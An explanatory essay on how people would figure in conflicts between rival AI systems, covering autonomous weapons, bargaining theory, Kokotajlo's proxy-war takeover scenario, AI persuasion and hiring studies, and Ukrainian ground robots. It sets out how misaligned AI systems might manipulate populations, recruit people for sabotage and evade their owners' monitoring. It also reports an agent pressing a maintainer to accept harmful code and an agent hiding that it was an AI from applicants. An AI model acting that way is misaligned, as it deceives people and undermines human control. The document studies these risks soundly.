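# The role of humans in conflicts between rival AI systems

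## What it means for AI systems to fight, and where people stand

AI systems are rivals when their goals, or their owners' goals, conflict. A fight between them could mean drones shooting at drones, one system breaking into the computers that run another, or an exchange of threats that never reaches violence. People might give the orders, do some of the fighting, keep the machines supplied, die because they live nearby, or have no part in the conflict.

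Two bodies of literature bear on the subject. The first concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Armies already own such weapons. The second concerns competition among advanced AI systems, some of which may come to pursue goals that nobody meant to give them. That literature consists mostly of argument and historical analogy.

### Three kinds of conflict

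In the most familiar kind of conflict between AI systems, states fight each other with machines under human command. A government picks the enemy, officers plan the attack, and some of the weapons then find their own targets. This seems to be happening already. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites reports of autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with autonomous capabilities have raised concern, and adds that the degree of human oversight varies. Such reports call for some caution, because an observer cannot tell from a burnt-out truck whether a pilot or a program chose it as a target.

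A second kind arises when rival owners delegate to AI systems that act faster than people can follow. The owners still set the goals. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents which serve their owners well can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge, and that delegation could increase the conflict's speed and scale. Suppose two states each hand their air defences to a system that responds to the other side's moves within milliseconds. Each response may be reasonable by itself, yet the exchange may still escalate far beyond what either government wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with flash crashes, in which trading algorithms react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in.

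Parts of this second case already exist. According to Hammond and colleagues, groups of AI agents trade assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. A war that runs mainly on such exchanges is still conjecture, and the experimental evidence is thin. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five language models they tried escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. This is a reason to worry about using such models as advisers, but it is much weaker evidence of how real forces would behave, with real losses and people who can countermand an order. The models tested are also old by now. Hammond and colleagues also allow that AI systems might instead help resolve conflicts, by searching a wider range of settlements than human negotiators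 do or by monitoring agreements better.

The third kind is a fight between AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Researchers call a system misaligned when it has goals that its makers or users did not intend. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein lists what such a system would need to wage war: goals that conflict with the other side's, the ability to anticipate an opponent's choices, and power on a human scale. He writes about war between AI and humanity, but the same conditions would apply to war between AI systems. He expects misaligned goals because developers cannot write a goal directly into a system, which picks it up indirectly in training, and because more power and resources help with almost any goal. He also describes how separate systems could organise by pooling money through digital banking, punishing defectors with cyberattacks, and building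 up shared protection schemes until these could resist a small state. Each step is conceivable, but none is a forecast with a date, and no war of this kind has taken place.

The boundaries between the cases are loose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which almost everyone dies, includes one that starts in the first case and ends near the third. Governments adopt drones to spare their soldiers, then hand over command of the fleets because no human staff can coordinate tens of millions of machines. Leaders who want to look tough write stricter defence policies into the software. In the end, without needing to disobey any orders, the drones fight on while the populations they were meant to defend die out.

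### How much control a person keeps

A drone is remotely piloted, not autonomous, if a person steers it from a distance and decides when to fire. Most of the ground robots now used in Ukraine are also controlled this way. A more autonomous weapon finds and proposes targets but waits for a person to approve each attack. Military writers say that this person is "in the loop". A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that attacks without needing approval, and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after the weapon is activated.

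The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes this as the standard definition. It expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (a human "on the loop"), but not those that need a person's approval to attack (a human "in the loop"). Landmines and missiles that home in on radar signals also qualify, so by this definition armies have had autonomous weapons for decades. Because this definition is so broad, Lundgren and Wood prefer to treat autonomy as a sliding scale and to ask which task the machine performs alone. They think a weapon that tracks a target a person has already identified raises fewer problems than one that finds the target itself.

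A group of government experts has worked on the same question under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, an autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. According to a UN transcript of September 2026, the group later distinguished cases where military staff have themselves identified a particular enemy formation from cases where they name only a class of targets and the system works out which objects to strike. The weapon still counts as autonomous in the second case.

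Humans can therefore exercise real control well before a weapon fires. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how this works on warships with the American Aegis combat system. A board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate.

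Feldman and colleagues expected that success would push people further out, first into the role of supervisor and then into that of "killswitch operator". They reasoned from unarmed combat, where a fighter who stops to think gets hit. They say the analogy covers only evenly matched opponents, and they predicted this shift only if no treaty prevented it. No such treaty exists so far. In November 2026 the parties to the convention agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one, Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

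### The places a person can occupy

Levels of control describe only the people who operate weapons, but most people in a war do something else or nothing at all. Eight positions cover the relevant possibilities.

| Position | What puts a person there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Decides whether or how to fight | A captain activates a ship's automatic defences |
| Fighter | Uses force directly | A pilot flies an attack drone from a shelter |
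| Worker | Keeps the machines running | A technician replaces failed chips in a military data centre |
| Recruit | Joins for pay, from persuasion or under threat | A student photographs a substation for an online client, which is an AI system |
| Target | Someone attacks the person on purpose | A missile crew aims at the engineers who repair enemy drones |
| Hostage | Someone threatens the person to gain a concession | An AI system threatens a city's water supply unless its rival withdraws |
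| Bystander | Suffers harm that nobody aimed at them | Debris from an intercepted drone lands on a farmer |
| Ally | Joins by choice and keeps a say in the aims | A government supplies an AI system with electricity in return for defence |

The student, the threatened city and the allied government belong to the third case, which is conjectural, though human powers have recruited, threatened and made alliances for as long as there have been wars.

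One person can hold several of these positions, even on the same day. An engineer at a power station that feeds one side's data centres is a worker for that side, which also makes her a target for the other. If the attackers threaten to destroy the station unless her government gives way, she is a hostage as well. If they pay her to damage a transformer, she becomes their recruit. Her neighbours, who don't work at the station, are bystanders to whatever happens there.

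In economics and political science, a principal is the party that sets a task, and an agent is the party that carries it out. Their interests may differ, which causes most of the trouble between them. For example, a general may want a hill captured, while the soldiers sent to capture it also want to survive. In the first two kinds of conflict, people are the principals and AI systems are the agents, though soldiers are agents too. In the third, an AI system could be the principal, with people working for it, knowingly or not. A proxy is a person, group or state that fights for another party's ends, whether or not it also has its own. The Afghan fighters whom the United States armed against the Soviet army in the 1980s served American purposes but also had ample reasons of their own to fight. A recruit or ally of an AI system could be a proxy in the same sense.

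The number of powerful AI systems also affects what people can do. In a unipolar world, one system dominates, and any serious conflict is between it and the people or weaker systems that resist it. In a multipolar world, several systems have comparable power, and people might play one off against another or be caught between them. Goldstein notes that strategic models of conflict stop being useful when one party is vastly stronger, since humans do not negotiate with the ants they step on. The model that follows therefore best suits a multipolar world, or one in which people still have enough power to make bargaining with them worthwhile.

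### Why rivals would fight instead of settling

A conflict of goals does not by itself lead to war. War is destructive, so two rivals who could foresee the result would both gain by agreeing to a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon turned this observation into a simple model that much later work has used.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a territory or a stock of computer chips. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Win or lose, A loses an amount a from the fighting and B loses an amount b, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets p − a from a war and B gets 1 − p − b. A prefers any peaceful share larger than p − a. B prefers peace if its own share is larger than 1 − p − b, which means A's share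 is smaller than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if A's share is between p − a and p + b, an interval called the bargaining range.

If p = 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting. The width of that range, 0.2, is the sum of the two losses, so as long as fighting causes any loss, there is some deal that both prefer.

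The result depends on the prize being divisible, or on one side being able to compensate the other in some other way. It also depends on neither side liking to gamble. Fearon thinks most state leaders don't, but an AI system might or might not be as cautious.

The costs a and b include only losses that matter to the decider. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and deliberately sets aside cases in which leaders enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he considers such cases very important in practice. These cases are central to the role of humans in conflicts between AI systems. Deaths affect a government's decision only to the extent that its leaders grieve over them, fear the voters, or need those people to keep fighting. They affect an AI system's decision only if it values those people or loses something when they die. Deaths that don't matter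 to the decider do not widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and the two sides are more likely to miss a narrow range.

Bargaining can fail even when a range exists. One reason is that the sides may misjudge their relative strength, since each may have secret information about its forces and a motive to exaggerate them. If A correctly puts its chance at 0.6 while B believes its own is 0.7, A demands at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, and no division satisfies both. The other main reason is that one side may not trust the other to keep a deal, for example because the other is growing stronger and could demand new terms next year. Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds them a less convincing cause of war. Powell (2006) argues that these too are problems of trust. Goldstein expects both main failures to be especially likely between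 humanity and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in sudden jumps. Two rival AI systems would have some of the same difficulties.

The model includes people only as part of a side's strength, part of the losses from fighting, or part of what the sides are fighting over. Views on their role in AI conflicts differ on whether rival AI systems would need people to command, fight or work for them and, if so, whether that need would protect people or give the other side a reason to attack them.

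## The view that AI systems would fight through people

AI systems with their own goals might not need robot armies to fight one another, because they could get people to do the fighting. In an online discussion about whether an AI system could take power from humanity, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sketched how this might happen. His opponent expected AI systems to behave for a while, since they would depend on people for electricity and hardware and would find it hard to feign loyalty while other AI systems were watching. Kokotajlo thought his opponent overestimated how united and competent humanity is.

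### The scenario, step by step

In his scenario, China, the United States and other actors all have misaligned AI systems. Each system convinces the people around it to obey by telling them that the other systems are worse. Most people think their own system is misaligned too, but they obey because they fear the others and hope that theirs is not so bad. The systems then fight wars with China and the United States as their proxies, until one system or coalition wins. Meanwhile, technology advances and the systems' control over people becomes firmer.

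Kokotajlo's story starts in a multipolar world, which he doubted would come about. In the same discussion, he gave a probability between 50% and 90% that one system or family of copies would be well ahead of the rest, or that the leading systems would have similar enough values to avoid a serious breakdown in cooperation. He offered the proxy war, which was not his main forecast, to show how people could fail to unite against AI systems even while those systems fought each other.

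The powers in the story also keep running systems they don't trust. An arms race could explain this. Suppose both countries would be safest if both switched their systems off. A country that does so alone has no system to counter the other's, which its leaders consider the worst outcome. Unless each can verify the other's shutdown, both systems stay on. Fearon describes much the same problem of trust between states, except that here each side also distrusts its own system.

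Persuasion comes next, and it may be easier than it seems. A system only has to convince people that its rival is more dangerous, not that it is benevolent itself. If every system is misaligned, much of what it tells them about the others will be true. But it has to be able to reach people, and its owners could try to prevent that by having other AI systems monitor it. Kokotajlo's opponent compared this to dictators who set up several security services to watch one another and the army. He conceded that such precautions are often said to weaken an army, so a government in an arms race might skimp on them.

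The scenario in which two countries' AI systems go to war through people assumes that the systems fail to reach a settlement and that people are still worth recruiting. If machines could do the same work more cheaply, the systems would have little reason to recruit people in either country. The scenario's ending also assumes that the winning system keeps control of the people who fought for it. People could foresee all of this and still go along with it, because each country would fear the other's system and so stick with its own.

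### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

Kokotajlo modelled the scenario on the Spanish conquests in the Americas. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (March 2020) had argued that a small force with a modest lead in technology and diplomatic skill can sometimes conquer a region vastly larger than itself. He suggested that people who think about AI takeover should picture a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than between humans and robots. In that war, the advised side wins, and the advisers end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.

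Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The governor of Cuba had earlier sent a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's, under Pánfilo de Narváez, to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men guarding the captive Aztec emperor, defeated Narváez on the coast in a surprise attack, and took the survivors into his own army.

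Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an Inca civil war. He took the emperor hostage, later killed him, and allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought each other over the spoils, but Spain kept Peru. Pizarro's partner Diego de Almagro seized Cuzco in 1537, then lost it and was killed the following year. Almagro's followers killed Pizarro in 1541.

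These troop numbers are rough. Kokotajlo is not a historian and took them from encyclopaedia articles, and a range as wide as 80,000 to 200,000 suggests that nobody kept a careful count. The Spanish sources are also biased. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that the conquistadors recast an exploitative project as a just war in their letters and memoirs. But their reliance on allies is not in serious doubt. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), lists as a myth the idea that a few white men conquered the Americas alone. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

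The conquest supports only part of the scenario. It shows that outsiders who are fighting each other can still recruit locals in huge numbers, and that locals may prefer an unknown newcomer to a neighbour they hate. Kokotajlo himself drew the lesson that people unite against the familiar enemy, who is not always the greatest threat. But the Tlaxcalans fought the Aztecs, not the allies of some other Spaniard, and Cortés and Narváez settled their quarrel mostly with Spanish soldiers. Peru is a slightly closer match, since Almagro crowned an Inca prince, Paullu, whose followers supported him in his feud with the Pizarros, though Paullu changed sides after Almagro's defeat.

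Kokotajlo's opponent objected that the Americas were a special case because the two sides had been isolated from each other, which left one far ahead in technology. The opponent added that modern competitors can hardly get that far ahead or keep a large project secret. Kokotajlo answered that the British took over India after more than a century of shared history and trade. His opponent replied that the Indians had started at a disadvantage, while humans currently have the upper hand over AI systems. As far as Kokotajlo could tell, the British had looked like the weaker side at first.

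India fits the scenario better than Mexico. Around 1750, the British and French East India companies backed rival claimants to the thrones of Hyderabad and the Carnatic in southern India. The companies fought each other through these claimants' wars, adding modest forces of their own, while Britain and France were officially at peace. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque also fought opponents who were not isolated. By 1513 he had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers plus local allies. Kokotajlo notes that in several battles Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did.

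The objection also partly supports the proxy scenario, in which AI systems fight through people. If rival states watch each other closely enough to stay level, a lone AI system is less likely to overpower everyone, but the proxy scenario begins with several evenly matched systems.

Some readers of the 2020 post thought that smallpox explained the Spanish victories better than diplomacy did. Kokotajlo answered that the disease also struck Cortés's allies and played no part in the Portuguese conquests. Others thought he had underrated horses and steel. The analogy with AI seems to have a more serious weakness. People build AI systems, supply their electricity and can switch them off, at least for now, whereas the Tlaxcalans had no comparable control over Cortés. An AI system would therefore have to win people over while they still had that power.

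### Whether AI systems can persuade people

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them to support it, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations took a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

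The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics by vote and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
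| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones made about 12. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An AI system trying to discredit its rivals could therefore use false claims as well as true ones.

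The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a fundraiser from a firm that had collected for that charity for years. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

That is still a long way from getting someone to fight. The participants had signed up for a paid survey, nobody told them whether they were talking to a machine, and the most they could lose was a pound. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation after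 four and a half months. Whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect is unknown. This matters a great deal here because an AI system that governs daily life could talk to the same people every day.

Rival systems would also be trying to persuade the same people. If both sides can reach everyone, much of their persuasion may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when all sides have access to the best systems, whoever builds and controls those systems gains leverage, for example by deciding which positions the systems will argue for. In Kokotajlo's scenario, each population listens mainly to its own system, which is plausible if governments block the foreign one. But a government that can block a foreign system can also restrict its own system.

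### Whether AI systems can hire people

An AI system can also pay people, and a market for this opened in February 2026. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can search for people, post jobs, and release payment when they receive proof that the work is done. They can do all of this through a software interface, without a person clicking anything.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs listed there on 20 February. Clients had posted 99 of them, or 32.7%, through the software interfaces. The share posted by AI agents is uncertain, because people can use those interfaces too and agents can post through the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the jobs drew about 51,000 applications, with a median of 29 each. Some of the jobs were plainly abusive, including account fraud,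 impersonation and scouting places in person. Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them, and all 99 jobs posted through the software interfaces carried the label "human".

The market for AI agents hiring people is smaller than its publicity suggests. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 jobs from a snapshot taken on 31 May. Almost half of them (48.5%) required someone to act in the physical world, but only 72 of the 779 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the client, and these came from 20 displayed names. Clients had cancelled more than half of the 779 jobs. One competing site had a single listing, and another had none. The Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered himself on RentAHuman for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent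 offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes most of what happens between agents and people as escalation, in which an agent that gets stuck asks a person for a missing document, an approval or physical help. Handing a person a whole job is not yet established practice. The review also warns that an agent that can buy someone's physical presence or identity is no longer confined by its software's technical limits.

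AI agents have also hired people for longer-term jobs, under supervision. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened a café in Sweden and a shop in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that an agent advertised for a barista for the café, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the shop, an agent called Luna hired the staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. It reasoned that saying so in a job advert would put off good applicants.

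A person's willingness to sell candles for an AI manager doesn't show that they would sabotage a power station for it. People can resist hostile requests even when an AI system hides what it is. In an August 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute found that an AI agent had pressed the maintainer of a software project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. But a system could split a hostile plan into errands that each look harmless, and Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers see the task but not its purpose. The evidence that AI systems could cheaply recruit people for small, vague jobs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they could raise an army.

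### Why human agents are unreliable

States have long paid others to fight for them, and it often goes wrong. The political scientist Idean Salehyan treats this as a principal-agent problem in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010). A government that arms foreign rebels saves money and the lives of its own soldiers, but it gives up some control because it can't see everything the rebels do and they want things that it doesn't. In *Surrogate Warfare* (2019), Andreas Krieg and Jean-Marc Rickli extend the idea of a surrogate to include militias, mercenary companies and machines such as drones. In each case the patron shifts the burden of war to the surrogate and loses control. Krieg and Rickli wrote about states that use machines as surrogates. In Kokotajlo's scenario the machines are the patrons, but the same difficulties arise because they come from the people doing the work.

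The mildest of them is shirking, when an agent takes the pay and does as little as possible. In a harmless example, one worker at Luna's shop came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, another employee said it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". A better system would probably remember its policies, but soldiers have more to gain from shirking than shop assistants do, since it may save their lives.

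Agents may also defect. Some of Cortés's allies later left him, and Paullu changed sides when Almagro lost. More recently, Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila take power in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997. The next year he ordered foreign troops out, and his former backers supported a new rebellion against him.

A recruit who doesn't dare to defect openly can inform secretly. Suppose she expects to earn another $10,000 from an AI system and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will find out if she talks to its rival. Informing would then cost her $3,000 on average, so a larger reward would be enough to persuade her unless she is loyal or fears something worse than losing the job. The rival system and the police can both make such offers to thousands of people at once.

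Finally, proxies have quarrels of their own. Rebels who receive weapons for one war may use them in another, or to settle scores in the next village. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés to bring down the Aztecs, not to serve the Spanish crown, and the alliance worked as long as he shared that goal.

Patrons' three main remedies, all discussed by Salehyan, are to choose agents carefully, watch them and punish them. Choosing well looks hard for an AI system. States often pick rebels who share their religion, ethnicity or ideology, which gives the two sides some common interest, but an AI system shares none of these with anyone. Luna offered some applicants a job after one phone call of five to fifteen minutes, according to The Next Web, and once tried to hire a painter living in Afghanistan to paint its shopfront.

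AI systems might monitor the people they recruit better than any government could. One system could read every report, check every photograph and track every phone for thousands of recruits at once. Clients on RentAHuman already ask for a lot of proof. In YeckehZaare's audit, 37.1% of jobs required a photo, 26.6% a video and 30.9% some proof of identity. Of the jobs from clients labelled as agents or bots, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of jobs from clients labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference only as a hypothesis, because he chose the comparison after seeing the data.

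How severely an AI system can punish people depends on what it controls. A system that only hires people can do little more than withhold payment, while one that runs a country's banks, police or food supply could do far worse. Its power over people would be more like a dictatorship's than an employer's, and rebelling would be just as dangerous. However, Krieg and Rickli describe a trade-off in which a closely controlled surrogate loses the freedom that makes it useful. A saboteur who must film every step is easier for the police to catch, and a commander who waits for approval will miss opportunities.

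### What a war through people would look like

Fighting through people would slow the systems down. Software can attack other software within milliseconds, but a recruit has to read the message, decide, travel and do the job, and winning over a population takes even longer. Cortés, who fought alongside local allies, needed about two years to conquer the Aztec Empire. An AI system could save time by recruiting many people at once, but this would make it harder to vet each of them and to hide the effort.

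Such a war would also be partly visible. Job adverts, payments and conversations leave traces, recruits get caught, and some of them talk. This gives governments a chance to notice and intervene, which they might not have in a war fought entirely between data centres. But they might misread the evidence. The police could arrest someone for setting fire to a substation and never learn that the client was an AI system, or they could blame a foreign government that had nothing to do with it. Such a mistake could start a war between people that neither AI system had planned.

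A conflict between AI systems would mix with quarrels that people already have. American and Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to fear each other, and a politician might welcome an AI system's help against a domestic opponent without caring what the system wanted in return. These quarrels would make it easier for AI systems to recruit people, but they would also make the conflict harder to end. Two AI systems might agree to share computer chips, but their human proxies might keep fighting for something else, such as a province or revenge. A settlement would then have to satisfy those people too, or the systems would need enough control over them to make them stop.

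## Whether machines can fight and sustain themselves without people

Kokotajlo's proxy war depends on people still being worth recruiting, but many military writers expect machines to take over more and more of the fighting. They tend to predict both that machines will replace people at the front and that people will stop deciding what the machines do, but either could happen without the other. A drone pilot in a distant city has left the battlefield but still chooses the targets, while an infantryman who takes orders from a computer still risks his life but decides very little.

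### Why people might drop out

Armies short of soldiers have the most immediate reason to use robots. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) quotes Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian unit of ground robots, as saying that Ukraine will never outnumber Russia and must gain its advantage through technology. Machines can also be cheap. Several Middle Eastern countries have fired $4 million missiles at drones that cost $50,000 to make, so the defenders paid 80 times as much as the attackers.

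Cheap drones still require many people if each one needs a pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects armies to move towards swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, he said that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies largely because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers one by one. Software might be able to do this, and could keep rearranging the whole force as the enemy moves. Scharre compares it to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which human teams would have to organise completely differently.

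Scharre's main argument is that combat could become too fast for people to keep up. Since at least the 1980s, air and missile defences have had automatic modes, because a crew may have too little time to respond to several missiles at once. Scharre imagines this small area of machine combat growing until swarms and missiles react to each other along an entire front. People could then change the general instructions, like coaches on the sidelines, but couldn't intervene in the fighting itself. He calls the point at which combat outpaces human thought a "battlefield singularity", a term he takes from Chinese scholars, and says that reaching it might take several decades.

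A government that distrusts automation might still adopt it because a rival has. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond to "Terminators" that made faster but bad decisions. Suppose one side's weapons wait ten seconds for a person's approval and pick the right target 95% of the time, while the other side's weapons fire within a tenth of a second and pick the right target 80% of the time. If whoever shoots first usually destroys the opponent, the more accurate side will rarely get to fire.

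Speed matters less in other decisions, and Scharre wants people to keep control of escalation. A soldier can make sense of a vague order to defend himself but not start a war, and Scharre is unsure whether an AI system would understand the consequences as a soldier does. He cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of five incoming American missiles because he distrusted the new warning system and thought a real attack would involve far more. Scharre's interviewer objected that today's language models can also reason about such things. That is a fair reply to the comparison with older, hard-coded systems, but it doesn't show how reliably a model would reason in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

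Armies may also automate slowly. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of American defence spending, by Bloomberg's estimate. He thinks the US military is at least five years behind the leading AI companies in adopting the technology. Competition could therefore push armies to automate for a long time before it removes people from most decisions.

In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2023) suggests that this may be the last century in which people matter on battlefields. He expects people to keep making most decisions for the next decade or two. After that, hypersonic missiles and swarms could become too fast for them, and fighting could spread to places where human bodies cope badly, such as space and the deep ocean. People would go from supervising machines to struggling to keep up with them, and might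 end up ruled by an AI system that makes all the important decisions.

Zweibelson calls *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) a thought piece, and much of it depends on AI that matches people at every mental task, which he considered decades away, if possible at all. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that estimate may be too cautious, but faster progress wouldn't show that his account of war is right. He also considers a war between superintelligent systems built by rival countries, and thinks people on either side would probably not be making the decisions. But he suggests that such a system might breed or enhance people as foot soldiers, so even in his account, people could lose command of a war long before they stop fighting in it.

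### What robots have done in Ukraine

Ukraine has tried harder than any other country to replace infantry with machines. In the summer of 2025, several small ground robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, drove towards a Russian trench in the Kharkiv region. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one robot blew itself up at the position while the others waited. Two Russian soldiers then held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender and walked to the Ukrainian lines, according to Deccan Herald. The Ukrainians had lost soldiers in earlier attempts to storm the trench.

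A video shows the surrender, so the army's word isn't the only evidence of the event. Zinkevych, whose unit carried it out, says it was the first time that robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová and colleagues found this claim hard to corroborate. If an earlier Ukrainian claim is true, it wasn't the first assault without infantry. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024) quotes a military spokesman who said that dozens of unmanned machines had attacked near the village of Lyptsi. The pilot of an FPV (first-person view) drone steers by watching live video from its camera.

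Another claim comes only from the Ukrainian military. In late 2025, its Third Army Corps said that a single robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with only light maintenance and a recharge every two days. That seems far from normal, since Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots last about 24 hours before the battery runs out or the enemy finds and destroys them. Even by this account, the robot depended on people, who had to recharge it more than 20 times.

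The use of ground robots has grown. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 9,000 front-line missions in March 2026, up from 2,900 in November 2025. Supply runs and evacuations probably make up most of the March total, which would fit with two other government figures. President Zelensky counted about 22,000 missions by drones and robots over three months in early 2026, and presented them as occasions when a machine had gone into danger instead of a soldier. In June, the ministry reported more than 50,000 supply and evacuation missions since the start of the year. Deccan Herald describes the March missions as ones by robots with explosives, guns or other weapons, which seems unlikely given these figures. All of the counts come from the Ukrainian government, and none includes a separate total for attacks.

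In one of the more elaborate attacks, in February 2026, a Ukrainian unit sent robots to a school in the city of Kupiansk that Russian soldiers were using to store ammunition and launch drones. Andrii Kopach, an officer in the unit, told Deccan Herald that the robots went at night, in a snowstorm that kept Russian drones away. One fired rockets to drive the soldiers back from the windows. Two others then exploded in or near the building, which collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. One man crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him. This account, too, comes only from the Ukrainian military. No Ukrainian had to approach the school, but the attack endangered the people inside as much as an infantry assault would have.

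The largest attack by ground robots may have taken place at the end of October 2026. Russian military channels published footage and claimed that 28 Ukrainian robots had advanced near Lyman in eastern Ukraine. They said 18 carried pairs of grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives meant to blow up with the vehicle. Russian drones reportedly destroyed them all. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed the number of robots or the outcome, and that the Ukrainian command had not commented on the attack by 6 November.

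The military journalist David Axe is more confident. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) accepts that the Russian drones won but thinks the next 28 robots might get through. He calls the attack the largest confirmed of its kind, although his description of the robots matches the one from the Russian channels. He notes that the Russian video is an edited montage that doesn't show whether any robot came close enough to attack. The Russians had a motive to exaggerate how many robots they destroyed, and the Ukrainians have a motive to advertise their successes to allies and buyers.

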